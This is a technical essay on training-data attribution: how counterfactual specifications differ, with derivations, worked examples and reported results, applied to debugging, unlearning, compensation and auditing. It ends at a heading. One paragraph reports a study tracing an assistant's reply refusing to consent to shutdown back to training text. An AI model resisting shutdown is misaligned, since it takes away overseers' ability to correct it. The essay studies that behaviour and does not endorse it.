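# Which counterfactual training-data attribution should answer in debugging, unlearning, creator compensation and safety auditing

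## What a training-data counterfactual specifies

Training-data attribution traces a trained model's behavior back to the data it learned from. It usually produces an attribution score, which measures how much a training example or group of examples contributed to a specified behavior. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists data selection, compliance with privacy and copyright rules, data pricing and the diagnosis of failures such as hallucination among its uses. Most scores represent a counterfactual comparison between the actual model and the one that would exist if the training data had been different. Retraining a modern system for every example of interest takes far too much compute, so most research focuses on estimates that need less. But the training data could differ in several ways, and people who ask for a score often have different changes in mind.

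Suppose a company trains a language model on a large text collection that includes a music forum's archive, and four people ask the company how the archive affected the model.

An engineer whose model gives the wrong release year for an album suspects that a post in the forum archive contains the wrong year. She wants to know which posts she would have to correct or drop for the model to get this one answer right. A former member of the forum wants his posts deleted, and wants the company to end up with the kind of model it would have had without them, whatever anybody types into it. A musician whose lyrics fans have quoted all over the archive wants payment. The company might tell her that the model would be much the same without her lyrics because other songs would have filled the gap. That may be true, but it may be equally true of every other songwriter in the collection considered alone,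 so she needs some division of credit among all of them. An auditor has noticed that the model insults users in a small share of conversations, and she wants to know whether the archive raised that share.

For the same archive and model, the correct answer could be "nothing" for the engineer, because the model also picked up the wrong year from another site, and "a good deal" for the auditor.

### Behavior, intervention and training process

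Write the training set as $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$, where each $z_i$ is one example, such as a labeled image or a passage of text. A loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, predicts the example $z$. In the textbook case the developer looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta),$$

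and these are the trained parameters. A behavior measure $B(q; \theta)$ is the quantity whose change somebody wants to attribute, evaluated on a query $q$. It can be the loss on one answer. It can also be the logit of that answer (the raw score a model assigns before conversion to a probability), the margin between this logit and that of the strongest rival answer, or the rate of insults over ten thousand prompts.

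Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, gather the choices behind a score into a counterfactual specification, $S = (B, P, T)$. $B$ is the behavior measure. $P$ is the intervention, the change to the training data: removing an example, giving it more or less weight, altering its label, adding it again. $T$ is the training process that turns the intervention into a counterfactual model, which might be complete retraining from random starting parameters, further training from the existing ones, or a single small update. The influence of example $z_k$ on the behavior at $q$ is then

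$$I_S(q, k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, B(q; \theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q; \theta_D)\,\right],$$

where $\theta_D$ is the actual model and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ the model that $T$ produces after the intervention on $z_k$.

The formula takes an expectation because training is random. The same recipe and data can produce models that behave quite differently, depending on the random starting parameters and data order. For this reason, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, study the distribution of models a learning algorithm produces rather than individual models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites the same randomness as a reason for caution about using single-example removal as a yardstick. The formula does not rule out comparing one deployed model with an average over retrained models, but a developer who does this will usually find a difference even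 when the intervention removed nothing, because the deployed model is itself one random draw. To isolate the effect of the data, she has to average over training runs on both sides of the comparison or choose a $T$ that starts from the deployed model.

The sign of an influence value can also be confusing. Li and colleagues define positive influence to mean that the intervention raises $B$, so when the intervention is removal, a negative value means that the example supports the behavior. But if $B$ is a loss, removing a helpful example raises it and gives a positive value. Other authors flip the sign so that positive always means "helps".

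The quantity $I_S$ is an estimand, the exact answer to one stated question, and any method for approximating it is an estimator. Two methods can rank the same training examples differently because of approximation error, where they share an estimand and at least one estimates it badly. They can also disagree because of specification mismatch, where they have different estimands. Li and colleagues found such disagreement even between exactly computed rankings. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, draws a similar lesson from earlier work, that one has to say what a method approximates before asking how accurately it does so.

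For the engineer, $B$ is the model's preference for the right year over the wrong one, $P$ is the correction or removal of a post, and $T$ can be any repair she can run, perhaps an hour of further training. The former member's request leaves $B$ open to every output and fixes $T$ at retraining from scratch, at least if the standard is retrain equivalence (a model that behaves like one trained without his posts). The auditor's $B$ is a rate over many conversations, and she may care as much about what the training recipe tends to produce as about the one model she is auditing. The musician's request does not fit a single $S$ well, because it needs many different interventions and a rule for weighing them against one another.

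### The unit, and how effects combine

The meaning of the index $k$ also depends on what counts as one piece of data. Deng and colleagues record attribution to single tokens (words or parts of words), concepts, samples, groups of samples and whole domains. Single samples are by far the most common unit. Rege treats the unit as a separate component of the question, alongside the quantity of interest and the treatment of data that arrives after the change. That last component matters only where a model's behavior affects the data it will later learn from. The natural units for the four requests are one training example for the engineer, one person's posts for the former member, a work or a catalog for the musician and a source for the auditor.

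The leave-one-out effect is the change in the behavior measure when one example is removed and the model is retrained:

$$I_{\text{LOO}}(q, k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, B(q; \theta_{D \setminus \{z_k\}}) - B(q; \theta_D)\,\right].$$

The leave-group-out effect replaces $\{z_k\}$ with a whole group $G$, all of it removed together before one retraining:

$$I_{\text{LGO}}(q, G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, B(q; \theta_{D \setminus G}) - B(q; \theta_D)\,\right].$$

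*GUDA* (2026) proposes a method for image-generating models and uses this definition with an image class or an artistic style as the group. It compares the full model with a model trained without that group.

The effect of removing a group of examples is not, in general, the sum of the effects of removing each one. If forty posts in the archive carry the same wrong year, removing any one of them probably changes nothing, so the forty leave-one-out effects add up to about zero, but removing all forty corrects the answer. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) raises this as an objection to leave-one-out questions for any dataset with copies or near copies, which are common in web text. Two posts may also have an effect only in combination, in which case removing either one removes the whole effect and the sum counts it twice. Summing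 scores takes little computation, since a developer can compute them once and pick the top hundred, but *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that it ignores all interactions between examples. For the musician, those interactions are most of the problem. One way of handling them is the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's marginal contribution over all orders of joining.

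Effects combine more easily across prompts. If the auditor's measure is an average over prompts, removing the archive changes that average by the mean of its effects on the individual prompts. This no longer holds if somebody takes absolute values, or keeps only the top-ranked examples for each prompt, before averaging. The auditor also needs to average the right quantity, because the mean change in loss on insulting replies is not the change in how often the model insults people.

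### From leave-one-out to the influence function

Computing exact leave-one-out effects requires at least one retraining per example. The influence function, an old tool from robust statistics, replaces the retraining with a derivative. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, using it to ask how a model's predictions would change "if we did not have this training point".

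Let $R(\theta)$ stand for the average training loss. Give one example $z$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$ and find the best parameters for the altered objective:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, the parameters are the original trained ones, $\hat\theta$. At $\varepsilon = -1/n$, the added term cancels $z$'s share of the average, so $\hat\theta_{-1/n}$ are the parameters from training without $z$. Because $\varepsilon$ can vary continuously, removal becomes gradual instead of all or nothing, and one can differentiate the parameters with respect to $\varepsilon$.

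At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, remembering that $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ itself moves:

$$\left[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon)\right] \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

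Now set $\varepsilon = 0$ and write $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which $z$ pulls the parameters. Koh and Liang interpret the Hessian as the resistance of the other training points. A single example can move the parameters far where the average loss is flat, but barely moves them where it curves steeply.

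The four people asked about behavior, and parameters are only the route to it. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d B(q; \hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla B(q; \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Multiplying by $\varepsilon = -1/n$ turns this rate into an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$B(q; \hat\theta_{-z}) - B(q; \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla B(q; \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

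To check the sign, let $B$ be the loss on $z$ itself. The right-hand side is then positive (unless the gradient is zero), as expected, because removing an example from the training set should increase the model's loss on it.

A one-parameter model shows how good the estimate is. Let the parameter $\theta$ be a guess at ten numbers, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(z - \theta)^2$ on each, and let $B$ be the guess itself. The best guess is the mean. Suppose the mean is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for that number is $5 - 14 = -9$, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the guess by $-0.9$. The other nine numbers sum to 36 and have a mean of 4, so the true shift is $-1$. Each of the ten single-removal estimates understates the true shift by the same 10%, so the ranking is exactly right. But if five of the numbers are removed together, their estimates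 sum to only half the true shift. The ranking can therefore be right while calibration, the agreement between the size of the scores and the size of the true effects, is poor. An engineer who uses the ranking to choose which posts to inspect will hardly notice the error. If removal effects were the right basis for payment, a company that paid in proportion to these sums would underpay large catalogs relative to small ones.

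$B$ can be any quantity with a gradient. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied an approximate version of the calculation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential training passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. $B$ here concerns that one reply, and attributing how often an assistant resists shutdown would require a different $B$. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the calculation used pretrained ones, so fine-tuning data could not appear among the causes.

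The derivation requires the objective to have a unique minimum, since otherwise "the parameters trained without $z$" does not pick out one model. Training must also have converged to that minimum, because the derivation starts from a gradient of zero, and the Hessian must be invertible. Koh and Liang meet these conditions by assuming a twice-differentiable, strictly convex average loss with a positive definite Hessian. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights satisfies these assumptions. Neural networks generally do not, because they have many minima and developers stop training before reaching any of them. In that case, according to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the Hessian is singular or indefinite and the formula is undefined.

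Practitioners repair the formula by replacing $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. Here $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature for the usual losses, and $\lambda > 0$ is a damping constant that makes the sum invertible. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the repaired formula approximates what they named the proximal Bregman response function. This function gives the parameters that result from changing the weight of $z$ while penalizing both changes in the model's outputs on the training data and movement of the parameters from their trained values. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) formulates the same construction for a group, with one common weight on all its members. In terms of $S$, the repair changes $T$ from retraining from scratch to a small adjustment around the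 existing model. This may be enough for the engineer, and Bae and colleagues argue that it can still find influential or mislabeled examples. It serves the former member poorly, because that request depends on retraining.

### Other families of methods

Gradient similarity estimates the change in $B$ after one small training step on an extra copy of $z$, starting from the existing parameters. With step size $\eta$, the estimate is $-\eta\, \nabla B(q; \theta_D)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_D)$, which uses a plain dot product of gradients and no inverse Hessian. Feature similarity, a related method that takes less compute, compares the model's internal representations of $q$ and $z$. Li and colleagues show that it is also an exact influence under a suitable $S$, but the corresponding training step ignores the example's label.

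Trajectory methods estimate how much the training steps that used $z$ changed the behavior over the course of the run. In TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, $B$ is the loss on $q$, and the practical version sums gradient dot products over saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1}, \dots, \theta_{t_m}$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i})^\top \nabla L(q, \theta_{t_i}).$$

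In the idealized version, with one example per step, the scores of all training examples add up to exactly the fall in loss on $q$ over training, which looks attractive for dividing credit. It is debatable whether this is a counterfactual at all. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the approach as holding the training set fixed and following the parameters through time, so no example is removed. Li and colleagues include it in their scheme as extra weight on $z$, with effects accumulated along the trajectory. Garima and colleagues similarly interpret the checkpoint sum as the effect $z$ would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint.

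Datamodels estimate the outcome of full retraining on different subsets of the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained many models on random subsets of fixed size, recorded $B$ for each, and fitted a linear function that predicts $B$ from which examples are present. The weight on $z_k$ estimates the average effect of including $z_k$ in such a subset. They trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled pictures. As in leave-one-out, $T$ is full retraining, but $P$ is inclusion in a random half of the data. That half is likely to lack some of the example's near copies, so the example may matter more there than in the full set.

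## Why exact answers to different counterfactual questions disagree

Suppose a developer trains a model on three documents, A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, and C is distinct. The behavior measure is 0 with no documents, 6 with A, B or both, 2 with C alone, and 10 with C plus A, B or both. Training is deterministic, and the developer has enough compute to retrain on all eight subsets, so all these values are exact.

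Removing either A or B alone from the full set lowers the total of 10 by 0, because the other is still there. Removing C lowers it by 4, and removing A and B together lowers it by 8. All four figures are exact, yet the three single removals account for only 4 of the 10. Adding each document to an empty training set instead gives 6 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C, which sum to 14.

A formula shows where the trouble lies. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for a document in the training set and 0 otherwise, and let $u = a + b - ab$, which is 1 whenever at least one of the duplicates is present. The value is then

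$$v = 6u + 2c + 2uc.$$

The product $ab$ inside $u$ cancels the value of a second copy, and $2uc$ adds a bonus for having C together with A or B. One fixed score per document cannot represent either product. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* about every method that predicts group effects by summing fixed scores, including influence functions and TracIn. Fitting a linear datamodel to the eight subsets by least squares gives each document a weight of exactly 3.5. C ranks above A by leave-one-out (4 against 0), level with A in the linear datamodel, and below A when each is the first document added (2 against 6). The Shapley value, which divides the full 10 among the documents, gives another exact answer.

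How much such interactions matter depends on the data. Heidari and colleagues trained transformers (the networks behind language models) on subsets of 24 groups of data, some designed to be redundant and others complementary. They then predicted the outcome of training on other subsets. With results from 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets, a predictor with interaction terms had 89% less squared error than a linear datamodel. In a less artificial test, fine-tuning on factual associations, interaction terms raised the share of variance explained only from 0.579 to 0.668.

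Now let two methods produce estimates $\hat I_1$ and $\hat I_2$ of a document's influence, under specifications $S_1$ and $S_2$. Their disagreement splits into three parts:

$$\hat I_1 - \hat I_2 = \underbrace{(\hat I_1 - I_{S_1})}_{\text{error of method 1}} + \underbrace{(I_{S_1} - I_{S_2})}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{(I_{S_2} - \hat I_2)}_{\text{error of method 2}}.$$

Better estimation shrinks the first and last parts but doesn't change the middle one. It can even widen the disagreement. A crude leave-one-out estimate that doesn't account for the duplicate might give A a score of 3, close to the datamodel's 3.5, and correcting the mistake would change the score to 0. Agreement between methods with different specifications is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate. Even when the specifications match, a disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong.

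### Varying one component at a time

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in a trained model simple enough for near-exact calculation. They used logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, to classify small grayscale pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The objective has a single optimum, and they ran the optimizer until the gradient was practically zero (a norm below $10^{-12}$). Each run used 20,000 training examples. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 candidate examples by influence, then changed one component of $S = (B, P, T)$ while holding the other two fixed. They repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to check whether the pattern holds in a model with many minima.

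Their measure of agreement is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of candidate pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones $-1$. A $\tau$ of 0.408 means about 70% of pairs are in the same order.

| Component changed | Comparison | $\tau$, FashionMNIST | $\tau$, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
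| $B$ | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $B$ | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| $B$ | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| $P$ | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| $P$ | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| $T$ | One training step and five | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| $T$ | One training step and inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The soft margin gives the same ranking as the loss because each is a strictly monotonic function of the other. The hard margin is the right label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels. The right label's logit alone doesn't account for the other labels, so a training example can raise it while raising another label's logit by more. Li and colleagues also found that the choice of $B$ matters when the task is to find mislabeled, corrupted or poisoned training data.

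For the intervention, they compared leave-one-out removal with giving the example extra weight. On FashionMNIST, $\tau$ fell from 0.980 at an extra weight of $10^{-5}$ to 0.771 at 0.1. If the objective is an average over examples, as in the derivation of the influence function above, a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies of one picture, so the weaker agreement with removing the original is unsurprising. Even at the smallest weight, the two calculations agreed on the direction of the effect for only 78% of candidates. Many effects are probably close to zero, where a slight shift flips the sign without changing the ranking much.

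Changing the training process produces the most striking disagreement. The influence function's inverse-Hessian response is nearly uncorrelated with the effect of one training step, although both are computed from the same parameters and gradients. They differ because the inverse Hessian divides the gradient in each direction of parameter space by the curvature there. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the query is equally sensitive to both. For a single step, an example with a gradient of 1 in the first direction outranks one with a gradient of 0.5 in the second. Dividing by curvature reverses the ranking, with scores of 1 and 50.

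However, Li and colleagues added a damping constant of 0.01 to the Hessian in this comparison, so the comparison does not quite represent free re-optimization. The two rankings also shared 38% of the candidates in their top 5%, while unrelated rankings would share about 5%. An engineer who inspects only the top of the list would therefore see more overlap than they would expect from $\tau$.

To isolate approximation error, Li and colleagues then fixed the specification and compared each shortcut with the quantity it approximates. They compared the first-order estimate of a training step with the actual step, and the inverse-Hessian estimate with full re-optimization under a finite extra weight. Agreement fell as the step or the weight grew, because a linear approximation gets worse farther from the point where it is made. The exception was the logit for single steps, where the first-order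 estimate is exact because the logit in logistic regression is linear in the parameters. The ten-number example shows the same growth in error. Giving the number 14 an extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the mean by $9\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, while the first-order estimate is $9\varepsilon$, which is 10% too large at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and twice the true value at $\varepsilon = 1$. The error factor in that example is the same for every number, but in logistic regression it differs between examples, so their ranking also becomes less accurate.

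The CIFAR-10 check reproduces the pattern for behavior and training process, but I would not attribute its near-zero figures for the intervention entirely to mismatch.

The removal and extra-weight calculations agreed on the sign for only 5% and 11% of candidates. Such consistent disagreement suggests a shift common to all candidates. One plausible source is that the network's training stopped early, so re-optimizing it changes its predictions no matter which example is removed.

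### What practical influence functions estimate

Bae and colleagues had isolated that effect in 2022. Influence functions match leave-one-out retraining well in regularized logistic regression but often poorly in neural networks, and earlier critics had called the estimates "fragile" and "erroneous". Bae and colleagues traced the discrepancy to five sources.

The warm-start gap arises because an influence function describes the neighborhood of the trained parameters, while retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum. Damping adds a proximity gap by penalizing movement away from those parameters. The non-convergence gap arises when training stops early, because further training without $z$ changes the model partly by removing $z$ and partly by training for longer. The other two sources of discrepancy are linearization error, from replacing a curved response with a straight line,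 and solver error, from approximating the inverse-Hessian product. Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they are differences between questions. Across the neural networks they tested, these gaps accounted for most of the discrepancy.

The proximal Bregman response function builds the three gaps into the target. Let $\theta_s$ be the trained parameters, converged or not, and $f(\theta, x_i)$ the model's output on training input $x_i$. The function returns

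$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta_s, x_i)\big) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2,$$

with $\varepsilon = -1/n$ for removal. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the part of the change in loss that a linear approximation at the old output misses. For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$, with output $y$ and label $t$, it is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs, and the label drops out. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the trained parameters therefore minimize the objective even if training stopped early.

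Bae and colleagues tested this by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, from each network's data. For a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with retraining from the existing parameters and 0.99 with the new target. For ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. For LeNet, an older convolutional network, the correlation with the new target was only 0.52. These correlations are rough because each is based on only 20 deletions.

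Retraining is not automatically a better target than the Bregman response. Someone who wants to know what $z$ did has no use for the effect of extra training, which the proximal objective removes. One could object that this target was picked to make influence functions accurate, and the objection has some force because nobody asks for a Bregman response by name. The argument for it also fails for anybody whose request mentions retraining, and it weakens for large groups of examples, since Bae and colleagues found that both linearization error and the warm-start gap grow as more data is removed.

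### One training run or the distribution over runs

Retraining also raises the question of which run to compare with. Write $f(\mathbf{w})$ for the measured behavior after training with weights $\mathbf{w}$ on the examples, and $\hat f(\mathbf{w})$ for a prediction of it. Averaged over training randomness, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(\mathbf{w}) - f(\mathbf{w}))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[f(\mathbf{w})].$$

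A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the second, which depends only on the training procedure. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) eliminates the second term by changing the question. It fixes the random starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the trained model depends only on the data weights, and predicts how that particular run would have turned out on different data.

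MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run. Each training update turns the current state of the model and optimizer into the next one. MAGIC starts from the derivative of the behavior with respect to the final state and works backward through the updates, adding up the effect of the data weights at each. The sum is the exact derivative of the behavior with respect to each example's weight. This is an influence function in the original sense, but it needs neither a Hessian inverse nor a converged model.

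MAGIC's predictions are very accurate for small removals. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual losses of an image classifier had a rank correlation of 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were also about the right size, which rank correlation doesn't measure. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, reports comparable accuracy for MAGIC after 400 retrainings of the language model GPT-2.

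Accuracy declines as the removed share grows toward 20%, because the method extends a straight line from the full dataset. In the three-document example, if B makes up for small reductions in A's weight as it does for A's complete removal, the slope for A is zero. The same holds for B, so an exact derivative would predict no loss from removing both, but the true loss is 8.

Compute is another limit. Each query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times the compute of training the model. This is manageable for one query but prohibitive for thousands. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights change the derivative only slightly, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the result then omits the effect of data seen before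 that point.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the randomness of training part of the question. Let $X$ be the behavior measure after a random training run on $D$, and $Y$ the same measure after a random run without $z_k$. Mean influence is $\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$, and variance influence is $\operatorname{Var}(Y) - \operatorname{Var}(X)$. Wasserstein influence measures how far probability has to move to turn the distribution of $X$ into that of $Y$.

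Mean influence and Wasserstein influence can pick out different examples. If a measure equals 5 in every run with $z_k$, but without it equals 0 in half the runs and 10 in the other half, the mean influence is zero and the Wasserstein influence is 5. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the mean prediction most, but a different point had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing that second point moved the mean only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run.

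When results are averaged over runs, the soft margin and the loss are also no longer guaranteed to give the same ranking. Suppose removing one example leaves $B$ at 0 or 9 with equal chance, and removing another always leaves it at 4. The first removal gives the higher average, 4.5 against 4. But if the measure is $\sqrt{B}$, a strictly increasing function of $B$, the averages are 1.5 and 2, and the order reverses.

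Noise may also explain why influence functions have often matched leave-one-out retraining poorly. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores of influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (which compares compressed gradients) vary with the order of the training data. Removing one example barely changes the distribution of models that training can produce, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect even a method that predicts this distribution well to correlate weakly with individual retrainings. They also prove that, under assumptions weaker than convexity, shifting each trained model by its influence-function estimate approximates a sample from the models trained without the example. Their experiments are small, and the proof requires training to settle into a local minimum, which seldom happens with large language models. For such models, it remains open how much of the discrepancy comes from noise and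 how much from mismatch.

### The linear datamodeling score

The usual accuracy test for attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define it as follows. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, all of the same size. For query $q$, let $F_q(S_m)$ be the expected behavior of a model retrained on $S_m$, averaged over training randomness, and $G_q(S_m)$ the attribution method's prediction, usually the sum of the scores of the examples in $S_m$. Over $Q$ queries, the score is

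$$\text{LDS} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{corr}_m\big(\operatorname{rank} G_q(S_m),\; \operatorname{rank} F_q(S_m)\big),$$

the average Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between ranks.

This test checks whether a method correctly ranks random subsets of the same size by their average outcome after retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore classify it as a test of mean influence, and propose variants for other features of the distribution. It does not check the magnitude of the scores, since multiplying every score by a thousand leaves the ranks unchanged.

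The correlation between summed scores and true values also depends on the size of the subsets. In the three-document example, the leave-one-out scores for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 4. For subsets of two documents, the true values are 6 for A and B together and 10 for either of them with C. The summed scores are 0, 4 and 4, so the correlation is 1. For single documents, the true values are 6, 6 and 2, and the same scores give a correlation of $-1$.

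Measuring the score adds further noise, because evaluators can average only a few retrainings per subset. Let $\lambda$ now stand for the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. Vary and colleagues show that, with $R$ retrainings per subset, this noise divides the ordinary correlation by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$. They estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for the older language model BERT on a question-answering task. On CIFAR-10, a method that predicted the average outcome perfectly would score about 0.77 with the usual five retrainings and 0.48 with one. Evaluators can correct this bias by estimating the noise from at least two retrainings per subset and subtracting it.

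Ilyas and Engstrom also report linear datamodeling scores, but they fix the seed, so their reference is the outcome of one run instead of an average. Specification mismatch may therefore explain some of the gap between MAGIC's 0.96 and its rivals' 0.25. The ceiling of 0.48 does not apply directly, because Ilyas and Engstrom drop little data, which weakens the signal, and fixing the seed should remove some of the noise. Mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the rivals' predictions were also off by orders of magnitude, and run-to-run noise would not produce an error of that kind.

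## Debugging: finding a faulty example and repairing the model

The counterfactual needed by the engineer whose model gives the wrong release year depends on how she plans to fix it and whether she can rerun the training. If she reads forum posts one at a time until she finds the bad ones, she only needs a ranking that puts them near the top. If she deletes a batch of posts and retrains, she needs the effect of removing the whole batch together. If another company trained the model and published only its final weights, she can't rerun the training and can only ask how the finished model responds to further training.

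### Ranking examples for inspection

Wrong labels are convenient for testing because experimenters can plant them and record where they are. Li and colleagues mislabeled about 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on all 45,000. They held back another 5,000 pictures with verified labels and ranked the training pictures by how much each one appeared to harm the model's predictions on this trusted set, where a good ranking would put the planted errors first.

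They scored the rankings by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. For the first $k$ examples in a ranking, the precision $P(k)$ is the share of them that are faulty, and the recall $R(k)$ is the share of all faulty examples that appear among them. Then

$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} P(k)\,\big[R(k) - R(k-1)\big].$$

Recall rises only at positions that hold a faulty example, so the AUPRC is the average of the precision values at those positions. If the only faulty examples in a list are in positions 1 and 4, the precision values are 1 and 1/2, and the AUPRC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores roughly the share of faulty examples, here about 0.2.

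Li and colleagues combined several estimators with several behavior measures. The table shows two of the estimators. TracIn sums gradient products over checkpoints, and LiSSA approximates the influence function's inverse-Hessian product step by step. The last column gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, after deleting the top 10% of the ranking and retraining from scratch.

| Estimator | Behavior measure | AUPRC | Mislabeled share of top 1% | Accuracy change |
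|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 81.0% | +1.06 |
| TracIn | Right label's logit | 0.602 | 97.0% | +3.20 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.468 | 90.2% | +2.23 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | 96.4% | +1.40 |
| LiSSA | Right label's logit | 0.421 | 99.5% | +0.11 |
| LiSSA | Hard margin | 0.587 | 99.2% | +2.21 |
| Random order | None | 0.198 | 19.4% | −1.67 |

Switching the measure from loss to logit raises TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowers LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421. TracIn did best with the logit at every noise rate from 5% to 40% and on all four network architectures, so its result isn't specific to one setup. An engineer could not have predicted this from the definition of either method. Li and colleagues advise trying several measures with each estimator and checking the result by removing data, which the engineer could do with faults she has planted herself.

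Methods that compare only the model's internal representations did about as badly as random order (AUPRCs of 0.216 and 0.197). They ignore the label, and the network represents a cat labeled "dog" much like any other cat.

How much these differences matter depends on how far down the list the engineer intends to read. The logit is LiSSA's worst measure by AUPRC but its best among the top 1% (450 pictures), where nearly every picture has a wrong label. Finding 400 errors takes about 400 checks with this ranking and about 2,000 in random order. People usually defend inaccurate attribution by saying that a person will look at the examples anyway, so a score only has to save that person time. This is right for label errors. The magnitudes can be wrong, and the score can even approximate some odd counterfactual, as long as the top of the list contains many faults.

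The reply helps only if she can recognize a fault. A wrong release year takes a minute to check, but a post that did damage by being slightly misleading may look fine. A clean top of the list also doesn't mean she has found most of the faults. Those 450 pictures contain about 5% of the planted errors.

The removal results are less consistent than the rankings. Deleting the top 10% by TracIn's logit ranking raised accuracy by 3.20 points, compared with 1.06 for its loss ranking, a gap that looks larger than the noise over three runs. But deleting only the top 1% lowered accuracy for every ranking, even when almost all the deleted pictures were mislabeled. The largest fall, 2.6 points, came from deleting 450 pictures at random, which should have made hardly any difference. Much of that is probably variation between training runs, so differences of about a point in the table are not very reliable.

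### Choosing the measure for a language model's fault

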